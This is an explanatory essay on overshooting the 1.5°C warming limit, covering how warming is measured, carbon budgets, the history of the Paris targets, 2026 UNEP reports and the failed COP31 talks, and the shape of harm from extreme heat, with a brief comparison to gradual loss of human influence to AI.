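# Temperature overshoot, the view that every increment of warming matters, and AI disempowerment

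## What a warming limit, an overshoot and a loss of human influence are

Temperature overshoot is a rise in global warming past an agreed limit, followed by a return below it. The limit is nearly always 1.5°C above the temperature of the late nineteenth century, which governments adopted in the 2015 Paris Agreement as the more ambitious of its two temperature goals. The world is close to passing this limit, and Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025) judge in *Overshoot*, a review of the research, that doing so is almost inevitable. They write that governments can then either hold the temperature as little above 1.5°C as possible or bring it back down.

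Some researchers have a related fear about artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that people will gradually give up their influence over the economy, the state and culture, and at some point be unable to get it back. The terms used to describe the climate problem are older, and warming is measured far better than the loss of human influence.

### Measuring a global warming level

A global warming level is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since 1850–1900, usually taken as a 20-year average. Scientists use 1850–1900 to represent the pre-industrial climate because it is the earliest period with good enough observations from around the globe, although a little warming probably took place between 1750 and 1850.

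Averaging over 20 years smooths out natural swings in temperature. Single years differ from the average by about 0.25°C in either direction, according to Reisinger and colleagues. One large cause is El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific in which the ocean releases heat into the air and raises temperatures worldwide for about a year.

This is why 2024 did not count as exceeding the limit. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) put that year at 1.51°C, but about 0.15°C of this was in addition to human-caused warming. The figure for 2025 was 1.39°C. When the 2024 figures came out, scientists estimated long-term warming at 1.34 to 1.41°C, as Health Policy Watch reported in *The Year 2024 Was Warmest-Ever on Record*. A single year above 1.5°C does not mean that the world has reached a global warming level of 1.5°C, according to the *Summary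 for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) of a volume by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science.

The rule still holds in 2026, though it is less reassuring than it was. Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitor, says 2026 is virtually certain to be the second year above 1.5°C and expects the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed 1.5°C too, as Xinhua reported in *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, projects about 1.7°C for 2027, when the present El Niño, probably the strongest on record, will have its largest effect. That is a little over a quarter of a degree more than human activity alone would produce at the current rate of warming. A year's rank also depends on the dataset used. Hausfather finds a 97% chance that 2026 will set a record in one major dataset and a less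 than 20% chance in another.

Averaging introduces a delay. A 20-year average centred on this year requires ten years of future temperatures. An average of the past 20 years is available now, but at the current rate of warming it would be roughly a quarter of a degree below the present level. The Paris Agreement does not specify a method, and scientists use several.

Forster and colleagues avoid the delay by estimating human-caused warming directly, combining observations with climate models and records of what has been heating and cooling the planet. They estimate that it was 1.37°C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C, and that it is rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C would take about five years, so warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030. Because the likely range is so wide, the world could pass 1.5°C without anyone being able to identify the year at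 the time.

### A limit, a tipping point and a curve

The 1.5°C warming limit is a level that people have agreed not to exceed. Negotiators chose it through a political process, with scientific advice about risk. A limit need not match any sudden change in nature, though people often talk about 1.5°C as if it did. Similarly, a town has good reasons to set and enforce a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, even though nothing changes suddenly in a car's brakes between 49 and 51.

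A tipping point, by contrast, is a level beyond which a system changes in a self-sustaining way that is often hard to reverse, and it exists whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Abrams, Lenton and colleagues (2023), in *Appendix 1 glossary*, the list of terms for a large report on the subject, stress that the change becomes "self-perpetuating", meaning that it continues even if the original push stops, until the system settles into a new state. The Greenland ice sheet is a standard example. As it melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes where the air is warmer, which speeds up the melting. Abrams and colleagues use "threshold" much more broadly, for any point at which an effect begins, so many thresholds involve no runaway change.

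The increment view holds that harm rises with each small addition of warming, so no single level, including 1.5°C, separates safety from danger. Much of the evidence for this view concerns extreme weather. Allan and colleagues report that every additional half a degree of warming brings clearly discernible increases in heatwaves and heavy rain, and they expect the heaviest daily rainfall to intensify by about 7% for each degree. Reisinger and colleagues make the same point about steps of 0.1°C.

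These ideas are compatible, because harm can rise smoothly over most of the range of warming and still jump at tipping points. Scientists know only roughly where those tipping points lie. Allan and colleagues say that abrupt changes such as strongly increased melting of the Antarctic ice sheet "cannot be ruled out", and that the probability of unlikely but very damaging outcomes grows with warming. A warming limit can therefore be a sensible precaution against crossing a tipping point.

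On the increment view, 1.6°C of warming is worse than 1.5°C and better than 1.7°C. It is therefore a mistake, on this view, to treat the limit as a tipping point and conclude, once the world has passed it, that all is lost and further effort is useless. It is also a mistake to infer that passing the limit does no harm because the number is a convention.

### Why warming follows the total of carbon dioxide emitted

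With many kinds of pollution, the harm depends on how much people are releasing now. Carbon dioxide is different: the warming it causes is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Allan and colleagues put the ratio at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. As a formula:

warming from carbon dioxide (°C) ≈ 0.45 × total emissions (in thousands of billions of tonnes)

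Between 1850 and 2019 people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives 1.08°C of warming. The best estimate of all human-caused warming for 2010–2019 was 1.07°C. The two figures are close partly by chance, because methane and other greenhouse gases added warming while aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, offset a similar amount.

The proportionality depends on two slow processes with opposite effects. After emissions stop, forests and oceans keep absorbing part of the carbon dioxide already in the air, which weakens its heating effect. Meanwhile, the deep ocean is still warming in response to past heating, so it draws less and less heat away from the surface. The cooling and warming roughly cancel, and the temperature stays about the same.

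Halving emissions would roughly halve the speed of warming from carbon dioxide but not stop it. Warming approximately stops at net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Reisinger and colleagues allow for temperatures to rise or fall by up to 0.3°C in the half-century after net zero. In some of the futures that climate scientists discuss, warming exceeds 1.5°C by less than that.

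The same ratio yields a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. Forster and colleagues set out the working for 1.5°C:

- Average human-caused warming over 2016–2025 was 1.24°C, and they expect gases and particles other than carbon dioxide to add 0.10°C. This leaves 0.16°C.
- At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
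- People had already emitted some 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and a further 7 billion cover effects such as carbon released by thawing permafrost.

People can emit about 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At the present rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, they will emit that much in a little more than three years.

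Once the budget is used up, reaching net zero only holds the temperature at its new level. Lowering it through carbon dioxide requires net-negative emissions, meaning that people remove more of the gas than they emit. Carbon dioxide removal is human activity that takes the gas out of the air and stores it durably. At the ratio above, each tenth of a degree of cooling would require about 220 billion tonnes of net removal.

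That figure assumes that the ratio works equally well in reverse. Allan and colleagues noted in 2021 that evidence for using it under net-negative emissions was limited. Reisinger and colleagues, reviewing later work, expect the ratio to differ little, if at all, between warming and cooling. Forster and colleagues think the assumption is probably sound when people exceed the carbon budget slightly, but cite model studies in which it holds less well for larger reversals. The ratio is therefore a fair guide for a return from 1.7°C, but it probably makes a return from much higher temperatures look easier than it would be.

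Methane is a partial exception to this because it leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide and its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. A lasting cut in methane therefore lowers the temperature somewhat, even without any removal. The drop cannot exceed the warming that methane and similar short-lived pollutants are causing when the cuts begin. For a related reason, net zero for all greenhouse gases together is a stricter goal than net zero for carbon dioxide alone, and under the usual accounting it leads to a slow fall in temperature after the peak.

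### The peak, the duration and the way back

Climate scientists use "overshoot" to mean going past a warming limit and then coming back to it, whereas in everyday English the word only means going too far. An overshoot has a peak, which is the highest warming reached, and a duration, which is the time spent above the limit. Reisinger and colleagues give the example of futures in which warming reaches almost 1.7°C around 2050 and returns to the 1.5°C limit by the end of the century. The peak is almost 0.2°C above the limit, and if warming crosses 1.5°C around 2030, this temporary overshoot lasts about 70 years, which is most of a human lifetime.

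Whether a future counts as an overshoot depends on the limit one has in mind. Reisinger and colleagues give the example of warming that peaks at 1.8°C and settles just under 1.7°C, which overshoots a limit of 1.7°C but permanently fails to meet a limit of 1.5°C.

The peak temperature depends largely on how much people emit before net zero, and how fast the temperature then falls depends on the scale of net removal. Both the peak and the duration of an overshoot matter for tipping points, because a system does not always tip as soon as the temperature passes its critical level. According to the review *The implications of overshooting 1.5°C on Earth system tipping elements*, some systems could avoid tipping if the temperature fell back below that level within decades. A system that responds slowly, such as an ice sheet, may survive a short period of warming that would destroy it if it lasted.

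When the temperature returns to an earlier level, other things may not. The reason is often hysteresis, which means that a system does not retrace its path when the cause of a change is reversed. For example, a strong gust can turn an umbrella inside out, and it stays that way even when the air is still, until someone pushes the ribs back. Two umbrellas in the same wind can therefore be in different states, one inverted and one not, because only one was hit by a strong gust earlier.

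Hysteresis does not necessarily make a change permanent, and a delayed recovery is not always a sign of hysteresis. Arctic sea ice, for example, should grow back as the planet cools, though it may lag behind the temperature by years or decades. The word "irreversible" can also be ambiguous, because Abrams and colleagues use it both for changes that persist after conditions return to what they were and for changes that take much longer to undo than they took to happen.

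Some losses fall outside all of these categories. Cooler summers in 2100 would reduce the danger from heatwaves that year, but would not bring back the people killed by earlier ones. Reisinger and colleagues therefore separate the hazard, such as drought, from the condition of the people who face it. A drought can leave families poorer and children's growth stunted after it ends, so the next drought of the same strength does more harm.

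### The same questions about human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. Human influence here means people's power to steer the economy, the state and culture through their choices, work and votes. A company might let software choose whom to hire because the software is cheaper, and a ministry might let it decide who receives a benefit because it is faster. Each transfer can be reasonable for those who make it. The fear is that institutions that no longer depend on people's work will have less reason to listen to them, and that the transfers will add up to a point of no return, after which people have no realistic way to recover their influence.

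No instrument measures human influence the way thermometers measure warming, and there is no agreed baseline like 1850–1900. A danger line for AI could be a limit that people choose, a tipping point in how institutions work, or a point on a curve along which every further transfer of influence to AI causes some loss. The climate case raises the questions of whether any such line still means anything after people cross it, whether they can regain what they lost after crossing it, and whether undoing the transfers would be enough.

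## How the 1.5°C limit changed from a maximum to a level to return to

The idea of a maximum temperature dates from the 1970s, when William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wrote that temperatures 2 or 3°C higher than at the time would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), a history of the target, calls this a tangential point in his papers. It was a rule of thumb, based on the reasoning that a hotter climate would be risky because people have no record of living in one. Nordhaus counted from the temperature of the 1970s, whereas later treaties count from pre-industrial times, so his 2°C was slightly hotter than theirs.

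Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute took up the 2°C figure in 1990 and proposed it as a limit. In the same report, they warned that warming beyond 1°C might already set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" in ecosystems. Governments later paid more attention to the proposed limit than to this warning.

### From a rule of thumb to a treaty

The climate convention that governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 sets no temperature limit. In Article 2, they agreed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not define "dangerous".

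In 1995, the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists who advise the federal government, proposed a ceiling on the global average temperature. *Scenario for the Derivation of Global CO2 Reduction Targets and Implementation Strategies* adds half a degree to the warmest global average of the last period between ice ages, 16.1°C, for a ceiling of 16.6°C. That was 1.3°C above the average at the time, which the council put at 15.3°C. The world had already warmed by roughly 0.7°C, so the ceiling was about 2°C above pre-industrial times. The council called the range within its bounds a "tolerable window". It also proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.2°C per decade, which human-caused warming now exceeds at 0.27°C per decade.

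This added the calculations to Nordhaus's argument and made 2°C a maximum, since any climate outside the window was considered intolerable. A year later the European Union's environment ministers, among them Angela Merkel, declared that temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level". According to Carbon Brief, they were the first political body to formally endorse the limit.

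Worldwide agreement took much longer. American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft summit conclusion in 2008. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, leaders failed to agree on a binding treaty and settled for an accord in which they recognised the scientific case for staying below 2°C. Small island states and many of the poorest countries wanted 1.5°C, and governments promised in the accord to consider that limit by 2015. Governments formally adopted 2°C in Cancun in 2010.

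The promised review changed how some negotiators thought about the 2°C limit. Between 2013 and 2015 they questioned scientists in meetings called the structured expert dialogue. The officials who ran it concluded that "guardrail" was a poor word for the limit, because it implied that warming below 2°C was safe. They preferred to call it a defence line, with less warming always better. So negotiators had heard the view that every increment of warming matters before they met in Paris.

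In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They set no date for either goal and did not specify what should happen if warming passed 1.5°C.

### Every increment

Governments then asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) compared a world at that level with one at 2°C and found clearly lower risks at 1.5°C. This gave 1.5°C far more authority as a limit, and newspapers turned the associated emission cuts for 2030 into a deadline of "12 years". But the comparison also showed that risk rises with temperature, since half a degree made a difference. Hans-Otto Pörtner, who co-chaired one of the working groups, told reporters that "every extra bit of warming matters".

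In the next round of reports this became the IPCC's standard language. In 2021 Allan and colleagues wrote that changes in extremes grow with every additional increment of warming. The *Synthesis Report* (2023) extended the claim from weather to harm, stating that every increment would intensify "multiple and concurrent hazards" and that losses and damages would escalate with it. Whether harm rises that smoothly depends on the kind of harm.

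The view that every increment of warming matters implies that a government that has missed 1.5°C should cut emissions further, but it doesn't specify how much would be enough. Much of the argument about keeping the 1.5°C limit depends on the lack of such a standard.

### How overshoot entered the scenarios

Climate modellers allowed for temporarily exceeding a warming limit long before diplomats did. Their scenarios are computed paths of energy use, land use and emissions through the century. The modeller usually sets a climate target, and a program searches for the cheapest way to meet it. For years, modellers commonly applied the target only to the year 2100, so a path could exceed the limit in 2050 and still meet the target.

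Discounting then made such paths attractive, because economists give costs less weight the later they fall. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a common choice, a cost of 300 dollars in fifty years counts for about 26 dollars today. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2075 will cost 300 dollars and avoiding a tonne now costs 50 dollars. Because 26 is less than 50, the program selects a path in which the tonne is emitted now and removed in 2075. Repeated over billions of tonnes, this choice produces an overshoot, even though nobody set one as a goal.

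Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues (2019), in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, objected to this design. They proposed that modellers first choose the peak temperature, then decide separately whether to cool the planet after the peak. Their design makes explicit how much extra heat people alive in mid-century should bear so that people today can pay less, a decision the older design hid in the discount rate.

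The IPCC sorted overshoot into classes. In its 2018 report, a path with "limited" overshoot exceeded 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, and one with "high" overshoot by 0.1 to 0.4°C, before returning by 2100. Of the 90 paths the IPCC classed as compatible with 1.5°C, only nine stayed below it throughout. In its 2022 report on mitigation, it placed 97 paths in the class with no or limited overshoot and 133 in the class that returned after a high overshoot, which now had an upper bound of 0.3°C. "No or limited overshoot" became the standard phrase in climate diplomacy, although it covered both paths that stayed below 1.5°C and paths that exceeded it, and a listener could easily miss the second group.

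Peters, a climate researcher at the CICERO centre in Oslo, thinks the debate started late (Peters, 2026). He writes that for more than a decade nearly all scenarios for 1.5°C have included overshoot, and that since 2015 there has not really been another way to reach the target. The few scenarios that avoided overshoot now "involve time travel", because their emission cuts begin in years that have already passed.

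### What changed in 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a report on overshoot on 2 September. *Climate ‘Overshoot’ Is Coming* (Berwyn, 2026) quotes its warning that "there are no good outcomes" if warming stays above 1.5°C. Peters called the UNEP report nice but "perhaps 10 years too late". He was surprised that it gave so little attention to immediate emissions cuts, since they are needed as much with overshoot as without it.

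Seven weeks later, the agency published its annual comparison of what countries emit with what their goals require, titled *The point of return* according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP now calls exceeding 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable", and says that the chance to meet the goal with no or limited overshoot has gone. It has instead defined a "lowest possible" overshoot path. According to the summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), if governments followed this path fully, there would be a 66% chance of keeping the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing the temperature back to 1.5°C or lower by 2100.

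They have pledged far less than the list requires.

| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP's lowest overshoot path | 18% | 45% |
| Countries' pledges, if they carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The path requires a cut of 69% by 2040. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that the pledges deliver, at best, a third of the cut required by 2035. It also reports UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. This estimate is consistent with the ratio between emissions and warming. Five years at 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year make 210 billion tonnes, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes adds just under 0.1°C.

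For the modellers, treating 1.5°C as a level to return to was an admission of an old assumption rather than a new policy. Peters is right that the scenarios had included an overshoot all along, as anyone who read past the summaries could have known. The size of the overshoot is new, however. A peak of 1.7–1.8°C exceeds the limit by 0.2 to 0.3°C, which the IPCC would class as a high overshoot. The best 1.5°C path still available is therefore of a kind once considered inferior.

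UNEP also changed the 1.5°C path it uses to measure the gap between the emissions countries have pledged for 2035 and those the path would allow. Its 2025 path assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. Against that path, the gap would now be 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Against the new path, which starts in 2025 and accepts a higher peak temperature, it is 16 billion. The change of path alone reduced the headline gap by 9 billion tonnes, more than a seventh of the world's present annual emissions. UNEP published both numbers, and it had a good reason to switch, because countries can no longer follow a path that required deep cuts from 2020. But if UNEP resets the path every five years because countries haven't made the cuts, each new path will accept a higher peak temperature while the stated goal remains 1.5°C.

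Officials described the goal in different ways. UNEP wrote that countries could still keep the goals of the Paris Agreement within reach. On the same day, UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, carried a headline calling the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable". The two statements seem contradictory unless the reader knows that the first is about returning to 1.5°C and the second is about never exceeding it. In November, a column by Clark (2026) ran under the headline *Earth has surpassed global warming targets*, although warming had not yet passed 1.5°C on the 20-year measure.

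### What governments wrote, and failed to adopt

Diplomats moved more slowly than UNEP. At COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, they acknowledged for the first time in a conference decision that the world was likely to overshoot 1.5°C and that they needed to limit the size and length of the overshoot, according to WRI, an environmental research institute. In the same decision, they still described what limiting warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot" would require, according to *COP30 decisions*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

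COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, was supposed to go further. The 19 November draft of its main political text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), expressed deep concern that peak warming was projected to exceed 1.5°C. In UNFCCC's later version, from 2 a.m. on 22 November, negotiators had added "in the next few years". Two paragraphs earlier, they had also inserted the full Paris goal, including both 2°C and 1.5°C, which made the admission harder to read as a retreat. Both versions contained the phrase "every increment of warming above current levels", and the later one repeated the increment wording in a paragraph on food, livelihoods and ecosystems. Under the proposed text, governments would also have held a high-level dialogue on the science of overshoot the following year.

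None of this took effect, because delegates did not adopt the final proposal, UNFCCC's *Antalya Pact* (2026), which reached them at 12:45 that day. They disagreed over whether the pact should refer to a transition away from fossil fuels, which the European Union wanted and a large group of developing countries refused. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises on finance. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and rely heavily on unnamed sources. Even by their account, a few small island states and some of the poorest countries joined the EU in telling the conference's presidency that they would reject a text without a roadmap away from fossil fuels.

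Delegates at COP31 adopted decisions on finance, adaptation and help for workers who lose jobs in the energy transition. They postponed the work programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on what national pledges should contain, the items that bear most directly on peak warming. *PIK assessment on the failure of the COP31 UN climate conference* (2026), by the directors of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a widening gap between goals and action and calls for carbon dioxide removal as well as clean power. *As Climate Overshoot Looms, Did COP31 Deliver Progress on Climate Action* (Guy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from the American campaign group NRDC, concludes that the conference failed on several fronts despite some progress outside it. Governments broadly accepted the language of overshoot but disagreed about what causes it.

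### What the limit still does

Lawyers have argued that the 1.5°C limit still applies after it is exceeded. In its July 2025 opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that governments had agreed under the Paris Agreement, relying partly on later conference decisions. The court held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and be able to make an adequate contribution to the goal. A country that breaches its obligations may have to stop the wrongful conduct and, where the legal conditions are met, pay compensation.

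The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody directly, though courts and litigants can cite it. The duty the judges described is largely one of conduct, so compliance depends mainly on whether a country does all it reasonably can, not on the global temperature. A country that does too little can breach the duty even while warming is at 1.4°C. Warming past 1.5°C would not prove that a particular country broke the law, and every country would still have its obligations.

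Some readers of the treaty go further and argue that it obliges governments to bring warming back to 1.5°C. Governments promised to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and did not say that the promise would expire. In Article 4 they also aimed to balance greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and reaching that balance for all gases normally makes temperatures fall slowly. On this reading, warming should peak "well below 2°C" and then settle at 1.5°C. UNEP relies on a similar reading when it calls a path that peaks at 1.7–1.8°C "still aligned" with the Paris goal.

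This reading is reasonable, but the treaty's text does not require it. Limiting warming to a level ordinarily means not exceeding it, and the treaty sets no timetable for coming back down. A government could argue that a world which peaked at 1.8°C and stayed there had met the "well below 2°C" part and had at least pursued efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. In the COP31 drafts, governments tied the 1.5°C effort to limiting the size and duration of an overshoot, which would have helped to close this loophole.

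The limit's most concrete remaining use is in judging pledges. The gap between current pledges and a 1.5°C path is 16 billion tonnes, compared with 6 billion tonnes for a path that stays below 2°C, so the same pledges would look much better without the 1.5°C limit. Climate Action Tracker, a group of analysts who rate countries' policies, also still measures against 1.5°C. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that in November the group projected 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under present policies and warned of an "irrecoverable overshoot". The word "irrecoverable" implies that the world can return from some overshoots, so the warning is about exceeding 1.5°C by too much to return. How much is too much depends on how much carbon dioxide people can remove.

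### The case against keeping the number

Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, argues against organising climate policy around a global temperature. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), he and four colleagues warned that when a deadline passes, people may see no sudden catastrophe and decide that scientists raised a false alarm, or they may accept drastic measures in the name of an emergency. In his book *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023), he added that global temperature is a poor measure of human welfare, and that governments that put controlling it first can neglect poverty, health and energy supply.

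He has a point about welfare, since two worlds at 1.7°C could differ enormously in suffering, depending on how poor their people are. His position is weaker on accountability, because governments can trade one welfare goal against another, while a single temperature can be converted into a quantity of emissions that outsiders can check against a pledge. Thomas Stocker, then a co-chair of the IPCC, similarly defended the 2°C target as pragmatic and simple to communicate. That defence applies equally to any other temperature, so it gives no reason to prefer 1.5°C.

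Other critics think 1.5°C is too high. In *Proposing a 1.0°C climate target for a safer future*, Breyer, Keiner and colleagues (2023) want governments to aim for a return to 1°C, a level at which the Stockholm researchers already saw danger in 1990. They can accept everything UNEP says about returning and still ask why the return should stop at 1.5°C. If that limit was a political compromise over how much warming to permit, there is no special reason to settle there. The main objection to going further is the amount of carbon dioxide that would have to be removed. At about 220 billion tonnes of net removal for each tenth of a degree, going from 1.5 to 1°C would take some 1,100 billion tonnes, equal to 26 years of emissions at the present rate, on top of whatever the return to 1.5°C had required.

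James Dyke, an Earth system scientist at Exeter, distrusts both the promise of a return to 1.5°C and UNEP's use of it. The argument goes back at least to *Climate scientists: concept of net zero is a dangerous trap* (2021), in which he, Robert Watson and Wolfgang Knorr wrote that the prospect of future removal had licensed a "burn now, pay later" approach. Each time governments missed a target, modellers added more removal to the scenarios, and the target still appeared achievable. The move from a gap of 25 billion tonnes to one of 16 fits that pattern closely. UNEP can reply that its path does not permit continued high emissions, because it requires a 45% cut within ten years. Peters takes a position between the two. He accepts overshoot as a description but calls the paths "fantasy" unless rapid cuts begin almost at once, and he doubts that the newest scenarios will return to 1.5°C at all.

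### How people respond to a lost limit

Officials worry that people will become fatalistic and see further effort as pointless once the limit is lost, or become complacent if they hear that engineers will bring the temperature back down later. There is little direct evidence about 1.5°C, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of related questions.

In the largest experiment on fatalism, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Reading gloomy climate news raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention did. But no intervention led people to put more work into a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several reduced it. The participants read about climate damage in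 general, and news of a broken promise could affect people differently.

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) tested complacency more directly in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*. They gave 984 American adults information about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Those who read about removal in general, or about two of the industrial methods, came to see climate change as less of a threat, which made them somewhat less supportive of cutting emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Any return to 1.5°C depends on removal, so a government that advertises the return risks the same effect.

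That risk arises only if people believe that temperatures will return to 1.5°C. Holly Buck, who studies the politics of carbon removal at the University at Buffalo, found that many Americans consider this implausible. Their doubt has some basis in expert opinion. In *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 211 IPCC authors, of whom 86% expected warming to exceed 2°C, and the median estimate was 2.7°C. Disbelief may protect the public from complacency, but it also weakens 1.5°C as a goal, because voters are unlikely to pay for decades of carbon removal to reach a temperature they don't expect to see again.

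## Extreme heat and the case for counting every tenth of a degree

The best evidence for the view that every increment of warming matters comes from extreme heat, which worsens steadily as the planet warms, with no known jump at 1.5°C. Allan and colleagues call it virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since 1950. They also estimated how much further this will go, using days so hot that an average place on land had one only every 10 years, or every 50, in the climate of 1850–1900.

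| Global warming level | Old 10-year heat: times per 10 years | Old 50-year heat: times per 50 years | How much hotter the 50-year event becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.2°C |
| 1.5°C | 4.1 | 8.6 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C | 5.6 | 13.9 | 2.7°C |
| 4°C | 9.4 | 39.2 | 5.3°C |

Extreme heat that used to occur about once every 50 years occurs about every six years at 1.5°C of warming and about every three and a half years at 2°C. Each tenth of a degree in between adds roughly one more such event per 50 years. These are central estimates with wide uncertainty ranges. At 1.5°C, the range is 4.3 to 10.7 events per 50 years.

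The frequency of the rarer event grows by a larger factor because of how temperatures spread around their average. Suppose the hottest day of each year follows a bell curve, and warming shifts the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the usual measure of its width. The hottest day would then pass the old 1-in-10-year level in about four years out of 10, and the old 1-in-50-year level in about seven years out of 50.

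The 10-year column seems to level off at high warming only because scientists count just the hottest day of each year, so the count cannot exceed 10 in 10 years. At 4°C, nearly every year reaches the old 10-year level, and further warming shows up as hotter days instead of more frequent ones.

### Three shapes of harm

Harm may not rise in proportion to the frequency of extreme heat. People acclimatise and buy air conditioners, which can slow the rise in harm, but other effects speed it up. *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* (Dodds, Vaughan and Hayman, 2024), a study for the British government, describes how heat raises demand for electricity just as power stations run short of cooling water and power lines can carry less, so blackouts become more likely when people most need cooling.

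Let T be the global warming level and D the harm done in one year, in arbitrary units. Much of the argument about limits comes down to which of three shapes D has:

- **A step.** Harm is zero up to 1.5°C and a fixed amount above it. Going from 1.5 to 1.6°C brings all the harm, and going from 2.0 to 2.1°C adds none.
- **A straight line, D = T.** Every tenth of a degree adds 0.1 units, wherever it falls.
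- **A rising curve, D = T².** Going from 1.5 to 1.6°C adds 2.56 − 2.25 = 0.31 units. Going from 2.0 to 2.1°C adds 4.41 − 4.00 = 0.41 units, about a third more.

A government that has missed 1.5°C has a reason to stop trying only if harm jumps at that threshold and then levels off. If harm rises in a straight line with warming, avoiding the next tenth of a degree prevents as much harm as avoiding the last one, and if the line curves upward, it prevents more. The increment view requires only that harm keeps rising, but campaigners who say that cuts matter more than ever once 1.5°C is lost are assuming that each tenth does more harm than the one before.

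The number of 50-year heat events added by each tenth of a degree rises as the world warms. It was about 0.4 over the first degree of warming, and is about 0.8 between 1 and 1.5°C, 1.1 between 1.5 and 2°C, and 1.3 on average between 2 and 4°C. These figures support an upward curve for the hazard, though at higher warming it steepens less than a T² curve. Whether deaths follow the same path will depend on how well people adapt.

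### A threshold in an unknown place

The increment view can hold even if harm really is a step, provided nobody knows where the step lies. Suppose that warming will trigger a single large loss, L, at some level between 1 and 2°C, and that every level in that range is equally likely. Warming of 1.1°C then carries a 10% chance of having triggered the loss, and warming of 1.5°C a 50% chance. The expected loss, meaning the size of the loss times its probability, is

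expected loss = (T − 1) × L

so each 0.1°C adds 0.1L. Someone who must decide without knowing where the threshold is should treat the step as a straight line. If some levels are likelier than others, the amounts change, but every tenth still adds something wherever the threshold might be.

The figure of 0.1L applies before anyone has learned more about where the threshold lies. If warming reaches 1.5°C and people can see that the loss has not happened, the threshold must lie in the remaining half degree, and each further tenth adds 0.2L. At 1.8°C, it would add 0.5L. The absence of a loss so far is therefore a reason for more caution, at least when the upper end of the range is firm.

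Once people learn that a threshold has been passed, avoiding the resulting loss is no longer a reason to limit warming if that loss cannot be undone, because the next tenth of a degree adds nothing to it. The case for cutting emissions then has to rest on other harms or on higher thresholds. However, some slow systems may survive a short time above their critical level, so a quick return below it could still prevent the loss. People may also find out late that a threshold has been passed, and until then they will go on making sacrifices to avoid a loss that is already unavoidable.

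Extreme heat probably does harm through many small thresholds, such as the temperature at which a crop fails to set seed, a rail buckles or an old person's heart gives out. These thresholds differ from place to place, so total harm rises with temperature in a nearly smooth curve, even if each threshold is sharp and precisely known.

### What falls back when the planet cools

Heat extremes are among the more reversible effects of warming. Dodds and colleagues compared two futures in a British climate model. In one, warming peaks at 1.9°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, and in the other it never exceeds 1.5°C. At mid-century, land is much hotter in the first future, but by 2100 land temperatures are the same in both.

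In an example from Schleussner, Warren and colleagues, days of extreme heat stress peak at around 120 a year in mid-century, then decline to around 110 by 2100 as warming falls from just above 1.5°C to about 1.3°C. At 3°C there would be about 180. Each tenth of a degree adds roughly four days as temperatures rise and removes three to five as they fall. The numbers are rounded, but there is no sign of hysteresis in them.

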